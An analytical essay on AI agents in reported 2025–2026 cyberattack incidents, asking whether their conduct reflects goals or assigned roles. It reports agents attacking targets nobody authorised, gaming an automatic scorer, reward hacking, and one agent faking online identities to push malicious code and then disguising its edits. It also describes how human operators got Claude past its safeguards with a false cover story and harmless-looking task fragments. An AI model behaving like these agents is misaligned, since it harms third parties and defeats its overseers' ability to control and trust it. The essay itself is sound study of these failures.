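# Do coordinated AI cyberattacks show goal-directed agency or role-following?

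## The reports and the question they raise

Since late 2025, AI companies, security firms and a British government institute have published accounts of AI agents that worked together to break into computer systems. In some cases, people directed the agents. In others, nobody had ordered an attack, but the agents broke into something while doing office chores or taking a test. The accounts have started an argument about whether such agents are pursuing goals or following roles. Agents that look for a way in, divide up the work and carry on after a failure behave much like people who want something. But language models also readily produce text that suits whatever role they are given, including "hacker" or "team leader".

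### How the systems work

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run in a loop so that it can take many steps towards a task. The model writes commands as part of its text, ordinary software runs them and feeds back the results, and the model continues from there. Calling the system an "agent" here leaves open whether it has agency in the philosophical sense, the capacity to act for goals.

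Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the model's instructions, tools, memory and limits. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions the model receives before any request from a user. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, by the security firm Irregular, includes some typical system prompts from experiments in which the firm's researchers built a mock company and staffed it with agents. One prompt described an agent as an expert manager with high-priority tasks and added "Do not take no for an answer!" Another described a second agent as an analyst who reported to the manager. A system prompt can assign a job title, a temperament and a task all at once, which is partly why it is hard to tell afterwards which of them produced a given act.

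The manager in that set-up is an orchestrator, an agent that divides work into parts and assigns them. The analyst is a subagent, which does one of those parts. The same model can fill both positions, with only the prompts changed. In the spying operation described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the orchestrator and the subagents were all copies of Claude, the company's model.

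Developers usually test agents inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep their actions from reaching other machines. Its builders determine how closed it is. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents open internet access. OpenAI tried to keep its agents separate but let them all install software from the same internal store, where the agents found they could leave messages.

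The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working out what to do, before it acts or answers. Investigators rely on it heavily because it reads like a record of reasons, although the model produces it in the same way as the rest of its text. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. A known problem with this method is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. For instance, a model that should repair a faulty program may instead rewrite the test that detects the fault. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described the July 2026 attack as an extended version of reward hacking. An attack may therefore result partly from the prompt an agent received and partly from what training had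 strengthened.

### Five reports

Most of the evidence comes from five investigations, two of them by the firms already named. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share models and data, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). AISI's *Incident Report* gives its own account of a test that went wrong. The Israeli company Dream recovered the working files of an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems and published its findings. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* dates their publication to 12 August 2026, and SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) summarises them more fully.

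| Report published | Source | Case | Who supplied the aim of attacking | Who supplied the roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Spies used Claude against about 30 organisations | Human operators, who picked the targets | Human operators, through prompts and a false cover story |
| March 2026 | Irregular | Office agents attacked a mock company's own systems | No person asked for a break-in; one agent urged another on | The researchers, in system prompts |
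| August 2026 | METR | About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face in July | OpenAI set practice targets; no person ordered this attack | Largely the agents, which sent one another assignments |
| August 2026 | AISI | Agents targeted real people and organisations during a test in July | Testers set a practice challenge; no person asked for real attacks | The task implied a lone attacker; nobody assigned team roles |
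| August 2026 | SecureWorld, on Dream's findings | Up to eight agents at a time attacked Taiwanese government systems | Human operators, apparently | The attackers' software, which gave each agent a target or technique |

The espionage case is the clearest. Human operators entered the targets, approved the step from scouting to breaking in, and decided what stolen data to keep, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and that the operation was defensive testing. They also split the work into pieces that each looked harmless. So spying was the operators' goal, and they gave Claude the role of a defender.

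Dream's case is less certain. Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, reported that the agents changed tactics and checked their findings without human direction at each step, and several headlines called the attack fully autonomous. Taiwan's digital ministry, in a statement carried in Egypt Independent's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), instead described a "hybrid approach" that combined conventional hacking with AI agents. The "apparently" in the table rests on a comment to SecureWorld by Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, that humans seem to have selected the initial targets and objectives. The operation later spread to suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and energy companies, and it is less clear who chose those targets.

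The claim that "nobody asked" also needs qualifying. No person at Irregular's mock company told an agent to break in, but the manager agent did. When the analyst reported that it lacked permission to open a document, the manager sent it increasingly frantic orders to exploit any weakness it could find. In the OpenAI and AISI tests, hacking was the assigned task, and the testers had switched off the filters that normally block it, but nobody had authorised the choice of target. Choosing an unauthorised target is serious, but it is very different from starting to commit crimes unprompted.

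The amount of coordination varies just as much. The Hugging Face attack grew out of a message board used by roughly 1,200 agents. Irregular's experiments involved two agents talking to each other, except for one scenario with a single agent. Most of what AISI recorded came from one agent working alone. It left public offers of collaboration and some accounts that later agents used.

### Two readings

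On one reading, the agents were pursuing goals, because the record shows them working towards the same outcome and changing their method whenever something got in the way. In AISI's worst case, an agent trying to solve its challenge invented several online identities to press the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI explained the deception as a by-product of persistence at a hard task. Faulty prompts were partly responsible, because they led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But it behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

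The Hugging Face record contains a similar case on a larger scale. Some agents persuaded others to volunteer for experiments that could ruin the volunteers' chances of passing the test, because the results would help the rest. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI systems. He said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that agents from different developers had repeatedly taken unauthorised routes when those looked useful.

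The other reading is that a model produces what its prompt, its role and its peers' messages call for, and in these cases they called for an attacker. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American. Irregular's researchers noticed that a refusal such as "access denied", which stops an ordinary employee, often leads a model to behave like a security researcher and investigate further. METR noted that agents on the message board may have taken requests from other agents as instructions, and that training had taught them to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. AISI could not establish when its agent recognized that its actions were reaching the real world, or how far it treated the exercise as fictional. An agent playing a villain in what it believed was a game might leave much the same evidence as one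 that was determined to win.

Mitchell and Hobbhahn differ more in tone than in substance. Mitchell attributes the incidents to reward hacking, in which a system reaches the goal it was given by a shortcut its designers did not want, so her explanation already involves a goal. She objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Hobbhahn's complaint is about authorisation, and it could hold even if the agents had no goals of their own. Both could accept the description in Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* that "humans defined the objective while the agents improvised the means".

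The remaining, narrower disagreement is about why agents improvise. An agent may find a new route because it is pursuing an outcome, or because it is playing a character who would find one. These explanations can be hard to separate. The prompt for Irregular's manager agent gave it both a task and the personality of someone who never gives up on tasks, so both explanations predict the shouting. Both can also be true, since many roles consist of pursuing a goal.

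Motives are easy to get wrong even when the actions are clear. A day after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) called the attack "a multistep plot of its own creation" to steal the answers to the test. Five weeks later METR, which had access to the agents' messages and chains of thought, found that the agents could already generate the answers and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune's guess was wrong, though reasonable given what anyone outside OpenAI knew at the time.

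### Orders and goals

Whether anyone told an AI to attack is a separate question from whether it was pursuing a goal, though much of the public argument treats them as one. A case of bribery shows the difference.

Suppose a manager tells an employee to win a contract, and she bribes an official. She was pursuing a goal her manager had given her, but she came up with the bribe herself. Now suppose the manager gives a second employee an envelope to deliver, and he delivers it without knowing or caring that a contract is at stake. He did what he was told and wasn't trying to win the contract.

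A third employee is harder to classify. He has joined a firm where salesmen always bribe the official, and he does it too because he thinks it is part of the job. Nobody ordered him to, and he may not be aiming at the contract either. Changing the circumstances would help show whether he is. If the official signs the contract before receiving the bribe, a salesman who only wants the contract will keep the money, while one who is doing what salesmen do will hand it over anyway.

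So whether an agent was ordered to do something is weak evidence about whether it was pursuing a goal. Axios reported a small case that resembles the first employee's. An Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one customer cancel another's place, and it removed a stranger from the list. The man had not asked it to do that, but it was still serving his goal, and we don't need to assume it had any other goal to explain what it did.

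### Why the answer matters

The answer matters first for deciding what to fix. METR has urged companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the attacks come mostly from assigned roles and prompt wording, better wording should prevent many of them. Irregular recommends explicit stopping points wherever an agent meets a security control, and caution with prompts that reward persistence. AISI had never told its agent to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with safety training.

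If training has instead left models with a strong tendency to reach the score by any route, they may simply try to get round a new instruction. The Hugging Face case gives some reason to fear this. The agents were told to use one specified weakness in the practice target and warned that any other approach would fail, but they put enormous effort into making other approaches look like the permitted one. According to Forlini, OpenAI also found that unintended communication between its agents rose sharply during training. Findings like these support changing how developers train and score models, which is slower and more expensive than editing a prompt.

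Limiting access helps whether an agent is pursuing a goal or following a role, because an agent without an internet connection cannot harass a stranger. AISI has since begun to build tighter network controls and live monitoring into its tests. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks monitoring was the common failure in otherwise different incidents. However, AISI had opened the connection to measure what the models could do under realistic conditions, and a test that cuts off all access measures less of this.

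Responsibility is the other practical matter. Martin told Scientific American that people must answer for what agents do, since people create them and give them their tasks. That seems right, but several people may fit that description. In the espionage campaign, the obvious candidates are the operators, who chose the victims and lied to the model. If an agent breaks in because its prompt forbade it to accept failure, the company that wrote the prompt bears much of the responsibility. If training led the agent to break in, more of the responsibility lies with the developer, because a customer who writes an innocent request has no practical way to see which tendencies training has strengthened.

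## Tests of goal-directedness

Most tests for goals go back to the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose usual example was a chess computer. A player could in principle predict the computer's next move from the physics of its chips or from its program. In practice, the player assumes that the computer wants to win and understands the position, works out the best available move, and expects that move. Dennett called this method of prediction the intentional stance, and he held that a system has beliefs and goals if the stance works on it. According to *The Intentional Stance*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, the only issue is whether you can predict a system by treating it as if it had purposes, as you can with good chess computers.

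Describing a system as goal-directed has to predict its behavior better than the alternatives do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of a falling stone. Physics directly predicts the stone's parabolic path, but if we say the stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola.

Goal-directedness and role-following are harder to tell apart in AI agents. After a failed break-in, "it wants the files" and "it is playing a hacker" often predict the same next move, so only the moments where their predictions differ help to distinguish them.

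### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They call a system a "device" if the best description of it is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an "agent" if the best description is something it tries to maximise. An observer starts with even odds between the two, watches the system, and updates by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

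Here $M_g$ is the probability that a goal-seeking system would have behaved in the observed way, averaged over all the goals the observer is considering. $M_d$ is the same probability for a mechanical system, averaged over all the rules. Each goal-seeking system usually takes the best action for its goal but sometimes makes a mistake and takes another.

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds strongly favoured the device description. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to 1. Even a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was classed as an agent. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classed as a device, although an onlooker might well say it "wants to avoid walls".

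In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course toward another. It looked like a device until the researchers allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals, and then it looked strongly like an agent. Similarly, an investigator who assumes that an intruder has a single fixed goal may mistake a change of target for aimlessness.

This calculation is hard to apply to the recent attacks mainly because it only compares the hypotheses it is given. Orseau and colleagues assumed that every behaviour comes from either a goal or a fairly simple reactive rule. The hypothesis that a model is continuing the story of a determined hacker fits neither category. It could be added as a third option, but it would first have to be precise enough to give a probability for each action, and that looks hard.

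### Changing the world and watching

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. The paper argues that watching what a system does is therefore not enough to identify an agent, and gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. Judging by results alone, we might credit the rock with the goal of stopping the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

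The paper's worked example is a mouse on a strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slides the opposite way from the one it chose. A mouse that is trying to reach the cheese goes right. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to notice, the mouse should start going left. It should also start going left if they leave the cheese alone but make the floor so slippery that it usually slides the wrong way, because choosing left would then usually take it right, towards the cheese. A mouse that turns right out of habit would keep choosing right in both cases.

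The same method can distinguish ends from means. Suppose the experimenters change the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. The equivalent test for an intruding agent would be to make stolen passwords useless, make sure the agent knows this, and see whether it keeps collecting them.

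The answer depends on which variables the experimenters list. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the real goal is missing from the list, their method will label one of the real goal's causes as the goal. Early guesses about the attack on Hugging Face went wrong in roughly this way because they left out the test's automatic scorer.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) applies similar reasoning to intentions. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome anyway would remove its reason for acting as it did. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it, even though he knew it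 would happen. In the example of the salesmen, the contract signed before the bribe was a test of this kind.

On this account, an agent intends the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to stop people from switching it off, because it would skip either step if that step's result were already guaranteed. An agent can therefore intend to break into a system without wanting to do so for its own sake.

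An agent's intentions also depend on its beliefs. Ward and colleagues borrow a well-known case in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend this death. Similarly, an agent that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise may intend to beat the exercise and have no intention about the company. It therefore matters that the UK AI Security Institute could not establish what its agent believed.

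An outsider cannot read a model's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the test that uses only behaviour. They guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. They tried this on GPT-4, now an old model, by telling it to make a user say "banana" and having the user ask about breakfast. GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana unprompted, it stopped hinting and agreed, but when the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. By this test, GPT-4 intended "banana" and did not intend "apple". When the researchers added that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", GPT-4 tried to elicit "monkey" first.

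Another trial was much less clear. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it and named the explosive in English. Applied strictly, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped helping once that outcome was guaranteed. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the recipe until the user named it. Or it may have known all along, and the new wording led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Any change to a prompt can have effects the experimenter didn't intend, which is a serious problem for testing language models this way.

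Rerunning the exercise with a full description of the scorer in the agents' instructions would test METR's account of the Hugging Face attack. The result would support the account if the attack stopped. If the attack continued, the agents either had some other reason or were behaving as such agents typically do.

### Putting a number on it

These tests mostly give a yes or a no, while goal-directedness seems to come in degrees. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. They call the score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

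$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{q\in Q_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D\Big(\ln q(D\mid I_D)-\ln\frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $U$ is the utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how well it meets the supposed goal.
- $\pi$ is the system's policy, meaning the probability with which it takes each action in each situation.
- $D$ is one of the system's decisions, and the sum runs over all of them.
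- $I_D$ is the information the system has when it makes decision $D$.
- $n_D$ is the number of options at that decision, so $1/n_D$ is the probability a random guesser gives to each.
- $Q_U$ is a set of imaginary policies, and $q$ is one of them. For each average level of success that is possible, the set contains policies that reach that level and are otherwise as random as they can be.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is an average over what happens when the system follows its real policy, and $\max$ picks the imaginary policy that predicts the real one best.

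The imaginary policies allow a system to count as goal-directed even if it pursues its goal poorly. A system that reaches its goal only 60% of the time is compared with an imaginary policy that seeks the same goal and also succeeds 60% of the time.

Suppose a system makes a single choice between two actions, only one of which achieves the goal, and picks the successful one 90% of the time. The imaginary policy that best fits its behavior does the same. The average logarithm of the probability this policy gives to the system's actual choice is 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.325. A random guesser gives each action a probability of one half, so its average is ln 0.5, or −0.693. The score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms).

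| How often the system picks the successful action | Score in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The steps are uneven because even a rare lapse subtracts a lot. Going from 90% to 100% adds nearly as much as going from 50% to 90%.

The scale has some odd features. A system that never picks the successful action also scores 0.69, because consistently avoiding an outcome is as unlikely to be an accident as consistently reaching it. MacDermott and colleagues note that such scores could be made negative. Scores also add up over decisions, so longer tasks allow higher scores. Easy goals tend to get lower scores. In a small grid world, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was three squares wide, since many policies would reach the wider goal without aiming for it.

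This last feature also seems right to me for break-ins, because an agent shows less goal-directedness by entering an unprotected system than by getting past a system's defenses.

An investigator could not calculate a goal-directedness score for a real attack from its logs alone, because the method requires running other policies in the same environment to see what they would achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested the method only on small problems and warn that it may be impractical on large ones.

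### Ability and effort

A system may also miss its goal because it is incapable, and MacDermott's score does not separate this from not trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to do so. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by using all of its abilities:

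$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities}-\text{random result}}$$

Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. The model would get 18 cm if it used all its skill, and it actually gets 17.4 cm. Its score is its improvement over random (2.4 cm) divided by the improvement it was capable of (3 cm), or 0.8. A model that is bad at measuring but does its best can still score 1.

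To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested the parts of the task separately. They asked it only to estimate a block's height, for example, and recorded its errors. Then they simulated a builder that made errors of that size but always acted on its estimates. The models worked in a text-only world of three to five blocks, where each measurement was slightly wrong and repeated measurements gave a better estimate. There were four tasks:

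- building the tallest two-block tower, which tests whether a model bothers to gather information;
- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, which tests whether it thinks hard enough;
- building those two towers while some of its actions go wrong at random and stray passages from Wikipedia interrupt it;
- doing all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Most were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and then built a poor tower without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their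 full abilities. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than weaker builders on the longer task.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order, with a few exceptions, when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring it up to its full ability.

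Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may therefore be doing what its training rewarded, rather than failing to try. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out models that reason at length before acting, because those models kept inventing the environment's replies.

The agents behind the 2026 incidents were newer and, if anything, tried too hard, so the results are a poor guide to them. A more recent paper, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), also examines what models represent internally. Its reason is that a capable model with the wrong goal may still look helpful, because looking helpful serves that goal. Good behavioural results then become weaker evidence of what the model is pursuing.

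### A thermostat, a chess program and an attack script

Three simpler machines are useful test cases for these ideas: a thermostat, a chess program that searches through possible moves, and a script that attacks computers by following a fixed list of steps.

| | Thermostat | Chess program | Attack script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does supposing a goal predict it better than knowing its rule? | About equally well | Yes, for anyone playing against it | No |
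| Does it adapt if its actions start having different effects? | No | Yes, if someone gives it the new rules | No |
| Does it change course if the outcome is already guaranteed? | It leaves the heater off, but follows the same rule | Usually | No |
| Does it reliably reach the outcome in normal conditions? | Yes | Yes, against weaker players | Yes, on the machines it was written for |

Dennett treats the thermostat as a borderline case. Orseau and colleagues explain that this is because "switch on when it is cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Under Kenton and colleagues' stricter test, the thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still turn it on in the cold and make the room even colder.

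The thermostat's designers, however, would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it as a single agent. Similarly, the attack script and its author have a goal only when considered together. By itself, the script will try every password on its list even when the machine's files are already public. The author does nearly all of the adapting.

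The script also shows the problem with judging goal-directedness by success. It might reach its target every time on the machines its author wrote it for, and earn a high MEG score.

A chess program that searches ahead will play quite differently if someone changes the rules it searches with, but a trained network that plays without search will keep choosing moves suited to the old rules until someone retrains it. Orseau and colleagues would still call such a network an agent, at least in the similar game of Go, because "it wants to win" is a short description, while a mechanical one would be an enormous list of numbers.

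Unlike the network and the thermostat, a language model can adapt to changes in the world while it works, even though its internal numbers also stay fixed. It reads the results of its actions as it goes, and it can read about such changes in its prompt. An AI agent told that the heater now cools the room will probably switch it off. Ward and colleagues rely on this sort of adaptation when they argue that we can reasonably ascribe intentions to GPT-4. This adaptation also separates an AI agent from an attack script, although an attacker can combine the two by having a script assign jobs and agents improvise as they carry them out.

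### Any behaviour fits some goal

The main objection to all of this is that goals are too easy to attribute. For any system, we can invent a goal that its behavior serves perfectly. We could say that an attack script's goal is to carry out its exact steps in order, and that a rock's goal is to be the size it is. If every system has a goal, we learn nothing by finding that AI agents have goals.

MacDermott and colleagues consider only goals about the state of the world, such as where the mouse ends up. They exclude goals about the system's own behaviour because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation would get the highest possible score for the goal of doing what it does. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be pointless for the same reason. Excluding these goals removes the most trivial cases, but the investigator still has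 to decide which states to consider, and the score will be misleadingly low if the real goal is not among them.

Another answer is to penalize complexity. In the most general version of Orseau and colleagues' method, each extra bit in the description of a rule or a goal halves its initial weight. A goal that has to list every step of the attack is as long as the script, so it has no advantage over the script. "Get the files" is short, so if it predicts a hundred different steps, that is a reason to prefer it to the script. I find this convincing for clear cases. In close cases, the result depends on what the observer already knows and the language they use for descriptions, and Orseau and colleagues accept that their measure is relative to the observer.

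In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett makes a related demand, which he calls the unity condition: the goal must unite behaviour that no single mechanism explains. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different signals. A physiologist would probably find nothing that those episodes share and other behaviour lacks, but they are all ways of getting food. A thermostat seems to fail this condition because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. An intruder that guesses a password, then writes to an employee, then searches for a forgotten backup would seem to pass.

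I think the most useful test is to observe the agent in new situations. Ward and colleagues describe an agent that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so watching the agent on those levels could not show whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level. An agent they trained with coins in many different places went for the coin instead.

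Invented goals such as "carry out exactly those steps" fail this test because they make no useful predictions about what a script will do on an unfamiliar network. Role-following does fairly well. "It is playing a relentless hacker" is short, accounts for many different actions, and predicts what the agent will do on an unfamiliar network about as well as "it wants the files" does. To tell these two explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the role while keeping the goal fixed, or the reverse.

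### Where the goal came from

Even a clear pass doesn't show how the system came to have the goal. Everitt and colleagues measure only effort towards the goal they put in the prompt, so a model that is also pursuing something else may be scored as making less effort. MacDermott and colleagues can search through many possible goals for the one that best fits a system's behaviour. This may reveal what the system is pursuing, but not who or what gave it that goal.

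They also prove that when an action can affect an end only through a single intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for the step as for the end. If an agent can pass a test only by getting a certain password, for example, it will score at least as high for getting the password as for passing. An investigator could not tell from the score alone whether the agent's goal was the password or passing the test. Kenton and colleagues' experiment of cutting the link between the password and passing could distinguish these goals, but it would not show why an agent had the goal of passing.

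Kenton and colleagues recommend including the process that created a system when analyzing thermostats. For an AI agent, that process includes the developer's training, the company that wrote the system prompt, the user who set the task, and perhaps another agent that passed on an order. Any of these could be the source of the agent's goal, so including the process doesn't by itself identify which one is.

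In one of Ward and colleagues' trials, a user told GPT-4 they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew an aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek help. Ward and colleagues attributed this intention to its training, since nothing in the prompt had asked for it. GPT-4 also passed the test in another case, where its aim of making someone say "banana" came from one sentence in the prompt.

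## Roles, played characters and where a goal comes from

A prompt can give an agent a job, a personality or the start of a story as well as a task. When the agent then does something alarming, people often say that it was only following its role. They can mean different things by this, and each meaning leads to different expectations about what the agent will do next.

### Jobs, characters and stories

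Some agents just do an assigned job. A subagent that checks a list of machines and reports back is like an employee asked to deliver an envelope. The assignment accounts for nearly everything it does, and if the orchestrator tells it to write the summary, it does that instead.

An agent that plays a character has more latitude because the character's temperament and aims imply actions that nobody wrote down. Irregular's frantic manager agent is an example.

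An agent can also continue a familiar story, even if nobody has assigned it a role. Language models learn from text that includes stories in which an AI finds out that people plan to switch it off and fights back. If an AI working as an ordinary office assistant reads emails that resemble the start of such a story, it may continue the story.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether text about AI has this kind of influence. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models, small by current standards, on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Stories about humans can also influence an assistant. In *Story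 Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained a model only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistant picked up traits from characters it resembled.

Assigned roles clearly affect how agents write. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), a simple classifier guessed from an agent's text which of 43 personas the agent had. It was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance.

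It is less clear how much roles affect what agents do. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of agents making clinical decisions together, cites earlier research in which the narrative framing of a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did. The persona effects that held up across narratives came from persona descriptions whose words corresponded to actions. If that holds for office agents, "Do not take no for an answer!" probably influenced Irregular's manager agent more than the words "expert manager" did, because the first phrase is close to an instruction.

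### The argument from role-play

The best-known argument that these systems' apparent motives belong only to characters comes from Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Training teaches a language model to continue a text in the way that such texts usually continue.
2. If the text so far describes a character, the likeliest continuation is what that character would say or do, so the model plays the character.
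3. The training text contains a vast stock of characters and plots, including AI systems that attack people to protect themselves.
4. The model does not commit to any one of these characters, and it has no aims of its own behind them.
5. So when a system makes threats or asks to be spared, it is playing someone who would, and there is no hidden agenda to discover.

Shanahan and colleagues support the fourth step with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then asks what the object was. The chatbot names something consistent with its answers. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits just as well, so it had not settled on an object before that reply. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the model similarly maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation, and that this range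 narrows as the conversation goes on.

The comparison fits the agents behind recent attacks less well. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a chatbot could settle on an object by writing it down in a monologue that the user doesn't see. Agents now routinely write out a plan in this way, and it stays in their context while they work. The first step of the argument is also dated, because it describes base models, which have only learned to predict text. Shanahan and colleagues said that the effect of reinforcement learning on their account was unclear. An agent trained heavily with reinforcement learning tends to write what earned high scores in training, which may not be what any character would plausibly write.

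In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose an updated version of this account, in which the first stage of training teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) accordingly treats the Assistant as a privileged persona, whereas the older account described only many temporary roles. The update helps explain why a model behaves similarly under very different prompts. It is also harder to test, because a character that appears under every prompt with the same aims looks just like a system that has those aims.

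Marks and colleagues leave open whether further reinforcement learning could produce agency that belongs to no persona. In a forum discussion of *The persona selection model*, readers took up this question. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* contrasts two possibilities. Either something behind the persona drives the behaviour and improving the persona is not enough, or the persona is most of what developers need to get right.

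### Attacking in character

Shanahan and colleagues did not think role-play made these systems safe. They pointed out that if an agent tricks someone into sending money to a real bank account, it will be little comfort to the victim that the agent was only playing a part. The same is true for the software maintainer whom AISI's agent pressed to accept malicious code.

A role can also be built around a goal, as one of their own examples shows. A model plays a dealer who sells cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play the dealer well, the model has to lie to the first buyer about the age and to the second about the mileage. If a buyer knew both, the model would have to try something else. Kenton and colleagues look for this sort of adaptation in an agent. Calling the behaviour role-play explains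 where the dealer's goal came from, but it doesn't show that the behaviour has no goal.

A model can play some roles without pursuing the character's goal. For example, it could play a hacker from a bad film by producing impressive-looking commands and announcing that it had gained access. A spectacular failure would fit that role as well as a success. An agent that checks whether its access really works, and tries again when it doesn't, is doing more than the role requires.

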